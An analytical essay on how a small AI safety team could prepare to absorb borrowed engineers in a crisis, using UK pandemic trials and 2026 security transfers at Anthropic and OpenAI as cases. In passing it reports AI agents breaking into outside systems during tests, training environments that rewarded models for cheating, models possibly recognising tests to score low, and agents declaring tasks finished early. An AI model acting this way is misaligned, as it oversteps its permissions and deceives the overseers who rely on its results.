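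But the data had large gaps, with smoking status, for example, missing for about 30% of patients. Staff were supposed to record test results on several set days of each patient's stay, but many research staff had moved to ordinary clinical work or were off sick. Even a plan prepared years in advance can require more work than staff can do in an emergency.

### Keeping a study ready

Britain had prepared these studies because of the 2009 influenza pandemic. Simpson, Beever and colleagues (2019), in *The UK's pandemic influenza research portfolio*, recall that although funders moved quickly in 2009, calling for proposals, selecting them and getting approvals took so long that some results came too late to affect care. By contrast, researchers who had secured funding for a study in 2008 published within weeks of the first British cases. So in 2012 the National Institute for Health Research (NIHR),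 which funds health research in England, paid for eight studies that researchers would set up and then leave in "hibernation" until the next pandemic.

Hibernating studies needed regular work. Hospital administrators kept trying to close studies that seemed inactive. One study depended on a medical records system that doctors were gradually abandoning, and another used paper forms while emergency departments were moving to electronic ones. In response, the researchers automated analyses so that substitutes could run them, and ran one study at a few sites every winter.

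The team behind ASAP, a trial of steroids for influenza, went further and rehearsed activating it. The exercise showed that the trial needed backup plans and named deputies, including one for the chief investigator. In *Blinded randomised controlled trial of low-dose Adjuvant Steroids in Adults*, Lim, Brittain and colleagues describe ASAP as an "off-the-shelf" trial with full regulatory approval. It would have given patients 6 mg of dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, once a day. RECOVERY gave the same daily dose, perhaps not by coincidence. But ASAP's approved plan was for influenza, and the next pandemic was caused by a coronavirus.

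### RECOVERY's first ten days

ISARIC's study could describe patients but could not reliably show whether a drug helped them, because doctors tend to choose who gets a drug for reasons that also affect survival. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning treatment at random. RECOVERY's investigators began drafting their protocol on 9 March 2020, submitted it for approval on 13 March and randomised their first patient on 19 March (Sandercock, Darbyshire and colleagues, 2022, *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial*).

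By 31 March, RECOVERY had 151 patients from 30 hospitals. By 24 April, it had 7,586 from 172 sites, as The BMJ's *RECOVERY trial* reported at the time. At its busiest that month, the trial recruited more than 400 people a day. The number of British hospital sites peaked at 185.

Each patient received either usual care or usual care plus one of four drugs. The investigators assigned twice as many patients to usual care as to each drug, and compared all four drugs with largely the same usual-care group. They calculated that they needed 2,000 patients on each drug and 4,000 on usual care, or about 12,000 in total. Four separate trials with groups of those sizes would have needed 24,000.

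The investigators stopped recruiting for dexamethasone on 8 June and announced the result on 16 June, nearly thirteen weeks after the first patient joined. The team of twelve faces a crunch of about the same length. Dexamethasone cut deaths among the most severely ill patients by a third, and Martin Landray, who co-led the trial, told The Biomedical Scientist's *Which drugs work* that its use became policy the same afternoon. RECOVERY also showed that neither hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug many people were promoting, nor an HIV treatment worked.

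### What hospital staff had to do

RECOVERY could recruit quickly because it required very little work from ward staff. *Large simple randomized controlled trials* (Buccheri, James and colleagues, 2025) traces this approach to ISIS-2, a heart attack trial of the 1980s whose organisers kept the work of enrolling a patient to a minimum.

Doctors could tell whether a patient was eligible for RECOVERY without special tests. Staff gave the patient a two- or three-page information leaflet, obtained consent and filled in a one-page online form, and the system assigned a treatment. Oxford Population Health, the university department that ran the trial, says that randomising a patient took five minutes on average, not counting consent. Staff filled in one more page when the patient left hospital or died, or after 28 days if that came sooner. The central team got most other information from national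 health records, using each patient's NHS number. At five minutes each, randomising 10,000 patients takes about 830 hours, or less than five hours for each of the 176 hospitals that had joined by then.

Staff completed the 20-minute training on their own. *Additional consensus recommendations for conducting complex innovative trials of oncology agents* adds that only people working outside their usual responsibilities needed training in the formal standards for clinical trials. Anyone with a question could call a 24-hour telephone line. These jobs were good queue entries because they had clear instructions, few dependencies and results that were easy to check.

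In terms of the formula from the first section, ramp-up time was about 20 minutes and each newcomer took almost no expert time, so a new hospital became useful almost at once. This worked because each newcomer's job was tiny. Ward staff didn't have to understand the statistics or decide which drug to test next.

### What existed before March 2020

| | ISARIC's British study | RECOVERY |
|---|---|---|
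| Protocol | 2012, with later revisions | 9–13 March 2020 |
| Ethics approval | England apparently in 2013, Scotland in 2020 | Within six days of submission in March 2020 |
| Forms and software | Standard ISARIC and WHO forms, existing database software | New systems, which three developers built and largely tested within a week |
| People in hospitals | Research nurses, administrators and medical students | Ward staff and an existing national network of research staff |

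RECOVERY's investigators wrote very little in advance, but they could draw on existing research staff and national health records. Two Oxford clinical trials units supplied programmers, statisticians and trial managers whose job was already to run trials. The NIHR's Clinical Research Network supported investigators and nurses in hospitals across the country, and many research staff moved to Covid-19 studies.

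RECOVERY also had government support. Regulators and ethics committees dealt with it immediately. According to *The RECOVERY trial platform* (James Lind Library), the chief medical officers of the four UK nations wrote to tell NHS staff that, where possible, they should give unproven treatments only as part of a trial.

A ready-made protocol would therefore have saved RECOVERY perhaps ten days, at a time when hospitals had few patients to recruit, whereas building a national research network from nothing would have taken years. For a safety team, this suggests that having several people who can teach and review is more useful than having detailed written plans. ISARIC's early start was still valuable, since its first reports would have been no use to the government if they had arrived in the summer. RECOVERY also started so quickly because its staff worked around the clock, which one of the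 trial's leaders called unsustainable.

### Trials that were too small

Researchers elsewhere also started quickly. *The worldwide clinical trial research response to the COVID-19 pandemic* counted 689 planned, ongoing or completed trials by 9 April 2020. Half aimed for 120 patients or fewer, and 110 tested hydroxychloroquine alone. At 120 patients each, those 110 trials would have needed about 13,000 people, more than RECOVERY had recruited by June. Much of the world had enough patients to get good answers but split them among too many studies.

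Suppose a drug lowers the death rate from 25% to 20%, the kind of effect RECOVERY was designed to detect. In a trial with 60 patients on the drug and 60 on usual care, the standard error of the difference is √(0.25 × 0.75/60 + 0.20 × 0.80/60), or 7.6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about 15 points either side of a 5-point benefit, so the trial can't show whether the drug helps or harms. With 2,000 patients on the drug and 4,000 on usual care, as in RECOVERY, the interval extends 2.2 points either side.

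Hutchinson, Klas and colleagues (2022), in *How informative were early SARS-CoV-2 treatment and prevention trials*, examined 500 trials that began in the first half of 2020. They called a trial informative if it did not duplicate an earlier one, had a good design and recruited roughly as planned. Of the 194 trials they could judge on all three criteria, 58 (29.9%) met all three.

That figure is probably too harsh. Their definition of a good design required double-blinding, meaning that neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the drug. RECOVERY's doctors and patients did know, so RECOVERY would have failed. Of 210 later-stage trials, 92 passed on design, but between 160 and 179 would have passed without the blinding rule. Blinding matters less when the outcome is death, because there is little room for opinion about whether a patient has died.

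The estimate of duplication depends just as much on definitions. It was 4.1% if two trials had to match in almost every respect, including the main outcome, to count as duplicates, and 81.9% if they only had to test the same treatment on similar patients at the same stage. Some trials differed only in whether they measured the time to death or the proportion of patients who died.

Some trials also started too late. Researchers in Wuhan planned to test the antiviral drug remdesivir on 453 patients, but the local outbreak subsided after they had recruited 237, and their result was inconclusive. RECOVERY's daily recruitment also fell steeply after eight to ten weeks, but by then the trial had thousands of patients.

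### Which decisions to make in advance

RECOVERY's investigators decided in advance the questions that thousands of people would otherwise have answered separately, such as who could join, what counted as the main outcome and when to fill in a form. They left other questions to a few experts, who could answer them later with better information. For example, the first plan was to recruit "as many as possible", and the target of 2,000 patients per drug came only in mid-May, once the death rate was clear.

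An independent committee saw the interim results, which the investigators could not see. It met every two weeks, whereas such committees usually meet every six to twelve months. It had no fixed rule for stopping a drug's trial, only an instruction to judge when the evidence was strong enough to change treatment nationally and globally. This judgment took experience, because the four drugs competed for patients, and continuing to test one that looked useless slowed the testing of the others. Two statisticians each wrote their own analysis code and compared results before every meeting. This caught errors and meant the work could continue if one of them fell ill.

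A safety team could divide its work similarly. It could set the definition of a failed run and the format for reporting results before a crisis, then let its experts decide which evaluations to add or drop as results come in.

### Where the comparison with AI safety fails

Doctors and nurses already knew how to examine patients, prescribe drugs and explain risks, so RECOVERY's 20 minutes of training only had to cover the trial's own procedures. The six engineers can program but have never tested a model for dangerous abilities, so no short course would prepare them for most of the team's work.

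RECOVERY's investigators also had an unusually clear question, whether a drug reduced deaths within 28 days, and national records showed who had died. They tested drugs whose side effects doctors already knew, and they enrolled a very large number of patients. *Additional consensus recommendations* lists these advantages among the reasons for the trial's success and notes that cancer research rarely has them. AI safety rarely has them either. A team may not know which dangerous behaviour to look for, and a model may score low on a test for dangerous behaviour only because it recognised the test.

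Splitting a job into five-minute pieces is worthwhile with 176 hospitals but helps much less with six engineers. The closest match to RECOVERY may be Anthropic's automated researchers, because a program could score their hundreds of attempts.

Advance approval carries over much better, because it does not depend on the newcomers' skills or on how clear the question is. The team of twelve could ask its employer now for standing permission to give transferred staff access to unreleased models, run cyberattack tests and use a set amount of computing power. An institute that expects to borrow AI specialists could agree contracts and security checks beforehand. On the earlier assumptions, the team loses 3 expert-weeks for every week the six engineers wait for permission. The request should name the kind of work and leave the model's name blank, as ISARIC's protocol did with the disease, because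 permission to test a named model may not cover a newer one.

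## The 2026 transfers of engineers to security work at OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each moved a large group of engineers from their normal work to security. This was close to a crunch, though there is little public sign that either company had prepared for it as ISARIC had. Security is a different job from AI safety research, but these engineers were in much the same position as the six in the example. They could program, they already worked for the company, and most were probably new to the subject.

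In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. OpenAI transferred engineers to security work the next month, but Anthropic had begun its transfers in April.

### Anthropic's transfer

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) explains that the security team decided the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its new model, Mythos, was good enough for well-resourced attackers to want it, and its staff were running autonomous agents on a scale that older controls couldn't handle. In early April the security team began directing a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary.

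About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily stopped training models to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before it could go back to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. The transfers therefore lasted roughly two or three months for most teams, about as long as the crunch facing the team of twelve.

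Anthropic says the effort reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data, set the company's computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, and made internal services verify each other's identity before communicating. Anthropic gives no figures for these changes and doesn't say what the exit criteria were, so outsiders can't tell how much the extra 150 people contributed.

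### OpenAI's sprint

Accounts of OpenAI's transfer differ slightly. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a Reuters report published in The Indian Express in early November, cites one unnamed person. According to this source, Thibault Sottiaux, an executive who oversees product development, reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers in August to improve its security infrastructure. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself said 25% of its product engineers took part in its previous security sprint.

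The difference affects how quickly the engineers can ramp up. Production engineers keep a company's live systems running, so they already know a good deal about networks and access controls, while product engineers build features and have more to learn. "Product" seems more likely to be correct, since the company used that word and it fits Sottiaux's job.

Taking part in a sprint could also mean working on it part-time. Someone who needs three weeks of full-time learning would then take fifteen weeks at one day a week, longer than the whole crunch. Part-time helpers are therefore useful mainly for work that needs almost no teaching.

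OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* probably describes the same effort. OpenAI declared an internal "code red" and brought together more than 250 people from its Security, Applied and Research groups, who covered over 100 service areas. It told its staff that the work "takes precedence over everything except critical business operations". The group closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day.

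That is a fast start, but some of the 53 may have been old reports that needed little work. A later version, OpenAI's *Defense Factory*, charts fixes over five full weeks and warns that a finding marked as complete may not have been independently checked. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how many engineers made up the quarter, how long they stayed or how soon they became useful.

### What the engineers already had

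On the first day, a transferred engineer has a working machine and an account, knows how to submit a change, and has colleagues to ask. Microsoft's new hires complained that they lacked most of these.

OpenAI's engineers had an unusually large head start because the company kept most of its code in a single repository. Anyone with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work, so an engineer who transferred could read an unfamiliar service's code the same day.

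Five people told Reuters that some staff had long worried about this openness. The repository was so dense that it may once have put off attackers, but AI agents can now search it. The security firm Hacktron AI said that in July three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI employees' accounts and reached the repository.

An AI assistant that helps new staff find documents can also help a spy find them. According to a court filing, an OpenAI engineer arrested over a hidden recording device had used an internal AI tool to search for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia.

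OpenAI says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and it has restricted access further. Anthropic spent part of its own surge removing standing access. The next engineers to transfer may therefore start more slowly, especially on a safety team, which often needs access to unreleased models and other restricted resources.

The team of twelve could request standing permission for transferred staff in advance, but that conflicts with this trend. A reasonable compromise would be for the company to approve named engineers now, turn on their access when a crunch begins, and have it expire when the crunch ends.

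### Work that needed little security training

Neither company mentions training in its account of the transfer. At Anthropic's scale, teaching would have taken a lot of the security team's time. If each of the 150 engineers had needed 40 hours with an expert, the total would have been 150 expert-weeks, and even 10 hours each would have taken 37.5.

They may have received much less, because some of the work needed little security expertise. For example, a security expert has to decide that clusters should block outgoing traffic by default, but the engineer who runs a service knows which outside addresses it must reach and can list them in minutes, while the expert would have to investigate. The engineer could be faster than the expert at a task like this, so p in the earlier formula would be above 1 and ramp-up time would be close to zero.

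Anthropic used people's knowledge of their own code more explicitly that spring, when it repaired its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and scoring rules it trains models on. Staff were producing environments faster than reviewers could vet them, and some environments rewarded models for cheating. In April Anthropic froze all changes for about a month. Specialists rebuilt the underlying system and the review process, while the people who had built each environment tested and fixed it. Each repaired environment had to pass review again before anyone could train on it, and rewards and environments now have to meet an agreed specification.

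Anthropic flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using. The environments' owners already knew the code, so they could start immediately. Judging the results was harder, and human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use for longer.

AI agents did much of the extra work at OpenAI. Codex generated all the fixes, while people increasingly set limits, handled exceptions and checked outcomes. Staff recorded what they learned in SECURITY.md files, which give agents context about a system, and in skills, which are reusable written procedures for agents.

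The agents also needed teaching, because their first severity ratings were too broad. Staff revised the rating guide and recorded the priority that reviewers expected for a finding and their reasons. A human newcomer could learn from the same examples.

Sorting findings before engineers see them also saves time. OpenAI's agents identified 37% of the findings as duplicates. If 1,000 findings went straight to engineers who spent half an hour on each, the duplicates would take 185 hours.

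The agents reproduced 19.5% of findings in a running system, but the rest weren't necessarily false, because some test environments didn't work properly. OpenAI rolled back only 0.53% of fixes, which suggests that few broke anything, though a fix that did nothing would also rarely need rolling back. Follow-up checks found that some accepted fixes had not yet reached every machine.

In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman advises other organisations to start their agents with skills the security community has published, then add their own standards and playbooks. He also recommends practising an AI-assisted investigation before a break-in happens. A safety team could easily copy the practice sessions, but it would probably have to write more of the skills itself, since its methods are newer and less settled.

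### What the insiders missed

Anthropic said its spring effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. The incidents it disclosed in July happened in a partner's test environment, where someone had left internet access open by mistake. The 150 engineers strengthened Anthropic's own systems, and more work on those systems would not have closed the partner's connection.

People who know a system well may also share its builders' assumptions, so it is worth bringing in some outsiders. Anthropic planned an independent review of the incidents with METR. On 2 November OpenAI announced that its next security sprint would include researchers from the security firm Cathedral Systems, who will use OpenAI's models to challenge the company's defences. Days earlier, Cathedral had said it broke into Anthropic's systems and reached internal Slack channels.

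Cathedral's researchers already have the security expertise that product engineers lack, and OpenAI's staff can explain the code to them. OpenAI has arranged the partnership before setting a start date, so the two organisations can settle access and confidentiality ahead of the sprint.

### Outsiders and the wait for permission

Governments have a harder problem, because many of the people they would need in an AI emergency work outside government. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a 2025 report on the US government, documents delays in hiring and security clearance that can hold up outside specialists before they begin to learn the job. It proposes preparing with rosters, agreements and exercises.

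The earlier formula can include this wait. If newcomers need w weeks to get through hiring and clearance, the time left for useful work falls from T − r to T − w − r:

G = N × [p × (T − w − r) − h/40]

The table applies this to six newcomers and a twelve-week crunch.

| Wait before starting | Gain, unprepared team | Gain, prepared team |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 expert-weeks | 25.5 expert-weeks |
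| 2 weeks | 0 | 19.5 expert-weeks |
| 4 weeks | −6 expert-weeks | 13.5 expert-weeks |
| 8.5 weeks | −19.5 expert-weeks | 0 |

Even a well-prepared team gains nothing if the wait reaches eight and a half weeks, and government hiring and clearance can easily take longer. The team would do better to turn newcomers away than to accept the losses in the table.

Outsiders can spend part of the wait learning from public material, such as ARENA's exercises and the Inspect tutorial. If the wait is eight weeks and two of the three weeks of ramp-up can happen during it, the prepared team gains 7.5 expert-weeks instead of 1.5.

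The report's three proposals would also suit a safety team. A roster could list who is willing to help, what they can do and what access they already have. An agreement with each person's manager or employer could settle in advance who pays them, how long they can stay and what they may see. An exercise could have the people on the roster try to log in and complete one small task. This would reveal missing permissions, as the rehearsal of the ASAP influenza trial revealed missing deputies.

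All three are easier inside one company. The team of twelve could agree on six names with another department's manager in an afternoon, and the company has already vetted and hired those engineers. They also skip parts of the ramp-up.

| Part of ramp-up | Engineer from the same company | Outside specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring and clearance | Mostly avoided, except for restricted projects | Needed in full unless arranged beforehand |
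| Accounts and tools | Mostly avoided | Needed in full |
| The team's code | Partly avoided, if the company shares its tools and conventions | Needed in full unless the team uses public tools such as Inspect |
| Safety methods | Needed in full | Mostly avoided |
| The team's priorities | Needed in full | Needed in full |
| Checking by experts | Needed, especially for judging results | Needed, but probably less often |

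The engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI could skip some of the training in methods because they could harden systems they already knew. The six engineers would not have familiar systems to work on in the safety team, so they would still need most of the training. Some of what they know could be useful if the team chose their first tasks to fit it. For example, an engineer who has run the company's computing clusters could check whether the evaluation sandboxes block internet access.

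## What a small safety team could build now, and the cost

Anthropic and OpenAI could move engineers quickly because many of them already knew the systems they had to fix. The team of twelve would borrow people who know little about its work, so it would gain more from preparing. The table lists seven things it could build in quieter months.

| Item | Expert hours to build | Upkeep, hours a month | Part of ramp-up it shortens | Evidence that it works |
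|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-command set-up and an access checklist | 30 | 3 | Getting permissions and a working machine | Moderate. Microsoft reports a 65% faster start with an automated set-up tool, but no control group |
| Short map of the code, with automatic checks for outdated references | 16 | 2 | Finding the right code and the reasons behind it | Mixed for AI agents, untested for people |
| First-week exercise that repeats one of the team's own results | 40 | 3 | Learning methods and how to judge results | Weak. Redwood used one but published no outcome figures |
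| Twelve recorded walkthroughs | 8 | 2 | Learning the code | Weak to moderate. One trial with five learners |
| Task queue with ten entries | 30 | 5 | Finding work and checking it | Moderate for AI agents, weak for newcomers |
| AI assistant connected to code and documents | 16 | 2 | Getting answers about the code | Mixed. It depends on how people use the assistant |
| Timed drill with an outsider | 20 | 3 | Faults in all the other items | Weak. Organisations run similar exercises but rarely measure the effect |
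| Total | 160 (4 expert-weeks) | 20 (half an expert-week) | | |

Only the hours for walkthroughs are based on a source. Beko's experts needed about 30 minutes to make a code tour, so twelve tours take six of those eight hours. The other figures are estimates for this imaginary team, and any of them could be wrong by a factor of two.

### Where the estimates come from

An AI agent can write much of a set-up script. In *BootstrapAgent*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had agents work out how to install 212 public software projects and save what they learned as scripts. A separate program then ran each script in an empty environment, so that leftovers from earlier attempts couldn't hide faults in the script. The process succeeded for 92.9% of the projects and took a median of 25 minutes each. Other agents that later used the saved scripts got the software running in 22.3% less time.

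Research code is harder for agents to set up. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could get one experiment running from each of 51 published research projects, given the project, its paper and a bare machine. The best of the five models succeeded on 51% of the projects. In 102 of the 181 failures across all the models, the agent stopped because it thought it had finished, often after testing something easier than the experiment. The benchmark researchers' own scripts worked for all 51 projects, but they had left out any project they couldn't run.

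So an agent could write the team's script, but an expert should decide what counts as success, such as roughly the expected score on ten questions with a model the team has already tested. The 30 hours also include writing a checklist of every permission a newcomer needs, who grants it and how long approval takes.

The 16 hours for the map should be enough to write about 100 lines of directions and the reasons behind 30 past decisions. The team doesn't have to write its own check for outdated references, because *Wait, wasn't that code here before?* (Tan, Wagner and Treude, 2023) presents a tool that scans a project's documentation whenever someone submits a pull request. An expert still has to reread the reasons, which takes about an hour a month.

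The estimate for the first-week exercise is the most likely to be too low. *Instructional Design to Development* (2016), from ATD, a trade association for corporate trainers, quotes a ratio of more than 40 hours of preparation per hour of classroom teaching, and calls such ratios "simply not believable" even if they are accurate. In another ATD article, a training manager cut the association's standard figures by 25% for new courses and 50% for revisions of old ones. Even at half the usual ratio, 40 hours is enough to prepare only about two hours of polished teaching.

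The exercise therefore has to be mostly the newcomers' own work on existing code. Wang and colleagues show how to shrink a real experiment. For one paper on a method of training language models, they cut the training run to 64 examples and three steps, which took minutes but still used every important part of the method. To pass, the run had to produce a file that only the paper's method creates.

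Before newcomers replicate the team's last cyberattack evaluation, they could run ten of its questions and confirm that the log contains the model's commands and the grades. Afterwards they would read two old results, one the team trusted and one it threw out, and write down which they think is which and why. An expert would spend perhaps two hours discussing their answers with them.

The ten queue entries take three hours each, and replacing the one or two that expire each month takes about five hours. Most safety teams already have a coding agent that can serve as the assistant, so its 16 hours are spent connecting it to the team's documents, limiting what it can open, and grading its answers to questions from past newcomers.

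### The drill

Software companies sometimes ask people to keep a friction log, a diary of their attempt to do something with an unfamiliar product. *An introduction to friction logging* recommends recording every search, command and reaction, including when they get frustrated or copy something without reading the explanation. New hires are good at this because they don't yet know how the product works inside. At Resend, an email company, every new employee keeps a friction log in the first few days, according to its article *How we use Friction Logs to improve the product*.

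The team of twelve could turn this into a two-day drill with an engineer from another department who has never seen the team's code. LYRASIS's *Docs Friction Logging*, a guide to testing documentation this way, recommends describing the task in at most two short sentences. The engineer might start at nine in the morning with the access checklist and this message: "You have just joined the team. Run ten questions from our last cyberattack evaluation on the old model and record the score."

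From then on, someone times the engineer, who logs every step. Nobody offers help. If the engineer is stuck on one problem for 30 minutes, they may ask one named expert, who gives the shortest answer that lets them continue and notes how long answering took. The person who wrote the evaluation should be unavailable, because they may be unavailable in a crisis. On the second day, the engineer tries a task from the queue.

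The team records the hours until the first correct score, the minutes of expert time used, and the number of questions that had no written answer. It also logs everything that went wrong. The log is probably more useful than the numbers, because one quick engineer can make poor instructions look good. The team fixes the worst problems and repeats the drill three months later with a different person and a different task. If it used the same task each time, it might improve the instructions for that task and leave the rest confusing.

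The first drill takes 20 hours, most of them spent on repairs. Later drills take about nine hours each. The lending department also gives up two days of an engineer's time, which isn't included in the table.

A team could improve its time in the drill by creating the accounts beforehand. Houck and colleagues argue that a measure is good if gaming it is itself an improvement, as when a Microsoft organisation gave new hires trivial first pull requests. Creating accounts early meets that test if the team would also do it in a real crisis. Picking the cleverest engineer for the drill does not, because it improves the time without making the team better prepared.

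Ordinary new hires can also keep friction logs, which takes almost no effort. But they usually get their accounts through the company's hiring process, whereas a borrowed engineer has to use whatever process exists for temporary transfers. The team should therefore run at least some of its drills with a borrowed engineer.

### When preparation repays its cost

In the first section's example, the team gained 6 expert-weeks from six borrowed engineers without preparation and 25.5 with it, a difference of 19.5. Building the seven items takes 4 expert-weeks and a year of upkeep takes 6, so preparation takes 10 expert-weeks in the first year.

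Let q be the chance that a surge of newcomers arrives during the year, and let v be the value of an expert-week in a crunch compared with one now. Preparation repays its cost if

q × v × 19.5 > 10

If an expert-week is worth the same now as in a crunch, the preparation is worthwhile only if q is above 10/19.5, or 51%. If a week in a crunch is worth three quiet weeks now, the threshold is 17%. The threshold falls after the first year because the team has already done the building work. Another year of upkeep is worthwhile if q is above 31%, or above 10% if a week in a crunch is worth three quiet ones.

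The preparation also helps with permanent hires. If a new colleague ramps up in three weeks instead of eight and then works at half an expert's pace, the team gains 2.5 expert-weeks. Cutting the expert's time from 40 hours to 10 saves another 0.75, for a total of 3.25 expert-weeks per hire. About three ordinary hires a year would therefore make up for all the time spent on preparation, even if no crisis came.

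| Ordinary hires that year | Chance of a surge needed, if a week in a crunch is worth one now | Chance needed, if it is worth three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 17% |
| One | 35% | 12% |
| Two | 18% | 6% |
| Three | 1% | Under 1% |

Whether a team expects to hire therefore matters about as much as whether it expects a crisis. Departures matter too, since somebody has to replace the people who leave. A director at Beko told Kara and colleagues that the people who understood its design decisions had left "with nothing and no guide for others". A recorded walkthrough would have kept at least some of that knowledge.

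### When preparation half works

Nobody has measured a fall in ramp-up time from eight weeks to three on a safety team. Suppose that the team builds everything in the table, but ramp-up falls only to six weeks and expert time only to 30 hours per newcomer. The gain is then

G = 6 × [0.5 × (12 − 6) − 30/40] = 13.5 expert-weeks

This is 7.5 expert-weeks more than the unprepared team gains, but the preparation took 10, so the team would lose 2.5 even if it had known for certain that the surge was coming. If a week in a crunch is worth three now, the surge has to be at least 44% likely for the preparation to be worthwhile. Each ordinary hire saves only 1.25 expert-weeks, so the team needs eight a year, instead of three, to recover the 10 weeks.

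This outcome is quite plausible. Set-up scripts and maps deal with the first obstacles, but learning to judge an evaluation takes longer and is harder to prepare for. If the six engineers are working by Wednesday but a month later still can't tell whether a model refused a task or failed at it, the preparation will have shortened ramp-up by only a week or two.

The estimate of 10 expert hours per newcomer looks safer. *Engineering onboarding programs* describes how the payments company Stripe put new engineers into groups of four to six, each of which spent one to four weeks on a project led by an experienced engineer. If one of the twelve spent half of each week leading the six engineers on a three-week project, that would take 60 hours, or 10 per newcomer. But this works only if the lead can answer all their questions, and the lead is one of the people the team most needs elsewhere.

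Building could also take longer than planned. In ATD's *How Long Does It Take to Develop Training?* (2021), 67% of 112 survey respondents named limited time, staff or money as a barrier to faster work, and more than a third said experts were hard to reach. If building takes 8 expert-weeks instead of 4, the total rises to 14, and the chance of a surge has to be above 72% for the preparation to be worthwhile, or above 24% if a week in a crunch is worth three ordinary weeks.

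The team can test whether these items help before building all of them. It can build two or three, then record how long the next hire takes to ramp up and how many expert hours that uses. If the first items barely change those figures, the team should reconsider building the rest.

### The case for preparing

Josh Clymer, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Planning for extreme AI risks* (2025) that a responsible AI company should spend most of its safety resources on preparation until AI systems meaningfully speed up its own research. This preparation is broader than onboarding and includes better security, raising awareness of the risks and getting ready to have AI systems do safety research. His argument supports an access checklist only indirectly, in that a company following his plan will suddenly have a lot of safety work for people and agents and will need a way to bring them in.

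Preparing early matters because the calm period may be short. *The Checklist*, an essay by an Anthropic researcher, predicts that AI systems will take on research gradually, but warns that this phase could end abruptly and that Anthropic will need to be more prepared than seems necessary at the time. A post on the AI Futures blog predicts that the leading companies will have to make high-stakes decisions on limited evidence under extreme time pressure. It recommends investing in planning and transparency, but only as a fallback if companies can't agree with each other and with governments to stop racing.

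In the 2021 post *How do we prepare for final crunch time*, Eli Tyre suspects that many groups of two to four people could greatly increase their output if they trusted each other, shared goals and knew how to settle misunderstandings. Documents can't create such groups, and he would want them to exist before the crunch. He says he is speculating from personal glimpses, and the idea is hard to test. But acting on it takes little effort, because the team can pair each engineer on its list with an expert for a drill.

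None of these writers estimates how likely a surge is. Better evidence comes from 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI each moved a large group of engineers to security work within a few months. For a safety team inside a company like these, a 17% chance of a surge in a given year doesn't look high, and even 51% might not be. But a small nonprofit can't assume anyone will lend it six engineers.

Teams may also prepare too little if nobody makes them. Mengesha argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that AI safety as a whole underinvests in responding to crises, because a few organisations bear the cost while the benefits spread to everyone. The same thing can happen on a team of twelve. If two people know the evaluation code, they would do most of the writing, and the benefit would go to their colleagues and future newcomers. The team's manager should schedule time for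 this work and remove something else to make room.

### The case against

Preparation takes time away from the team's research. Redwood's first paper on AI control took two or three people about four months, or roughly 35 to 50 expert-weeks, so ten expert-weeks is a fifth to nearly a third of the work behind a paper like that. Early research may also be more valuable than late research, because other people have time to build on it. If an expert-week in a crunch is worth only half as much as one now, the team loses more by preparing for a surge than it gains, even if the surge is certain.

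The strength of this objection depends on what the team would otherwise have done. A team with a promising result half finished should probably finish it. But ten expert-weeks are less than 2% of twelve people's working time in a year, and a team that hires regularly recovers that time anyway.

A second worry is that the crisis may be nothing like the one the team prepared for. Redwood lost faith in its chosen subject within weeks of advertising its training programme, and Britain's ready-made steroid trial was designed for influenza, but a coronavirus caused the pandemic. The exercise and the task queue are the most likely to be wasted if the team prepares for the wrong crisis, and they take up 166 of the 400 hours in the first year. Set-up, permissions and the drill would be useful in almost any crisis.

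The team can also keep a list of people with varied skills, since people from a single department may lack the expertise the next problem requires, such as biology. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) recommends surge arrangements to the US government partly because they let it draw on different talent as threats change, whereas permanent posts commit it to particular people.

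Better AI might make much of the work unnecessary. In four tests, the system in *HerAgent* (2026) set up 70–87% of the projects. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) claim in *RAT* that their system configures software better than human experts, although only 63.2% of the tests in Python projects passed in the environments it built. On a harder benchmark in *Speculative Forking* (2026), where the environment had to reproduce a reported bug and confirm its fix, four systems succeeded in only 11–31% of cases. All four used an inexpensive model and cost at most five cents per attempt, so a team with a better model and a few dollars could probably do much better.

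The objection is largely right about set-up scripts and descriptions of code, and it is a good reason not to have experts write anything that an agent could write during the crunch. But a person still has to approve an agent's use of an unreleased model, and an agent can't know why the team distrusted last year's result unless somebody wrote that down. If agents replace the borrowed engineers altogether, the walkthroughs and the exercise will be less useful, but the agents will still need the map, the queue and the tests of success.

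The break-in to OpenAI's shared repository showed that resources that help newcomers can also help a thief. A map of the code and an assistant that searches every document would add to that risk.

To reduce this risk and keep the benefit, the team should store the map under the same restrictions as the code it describes and let the assistant open only what the person asking could open. The drill can also test whether temporary access expires, by having the borrowed engineer try to log in the day after it is due to end. This check takes a minute. None of these measures stops a borrowed engineer from misusing access they properly hold, so the team should give each person only the access their tasks require.

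### What to build first

For six engineers working at half an expert's pace, shortening each one's ramp-up by a working day is worth 24 expert hours. The number of expert hours an item takes in its first year, divided by 24, is therefore the number of days it must save each engineer to break even in a single surge. This assumes that a week in a crisis is worth the same as a week now. The table ranks the items by judgement, based on this break-even figure, the evidence, and how useful each item would remain if plans changed.

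| Rank | Item | First-year expert hours | Days it must save each engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set-up and access checklist | 66 | 2.8 |
| 2 | Drill | 56 | 2.3 |
| 3 | Recorded walkthroughs | 32 | 1.3 |
| 4 | Map with automatic checks | 40 | 1.7 |
| 5 | First-week exercise | 76 | 3.2 |
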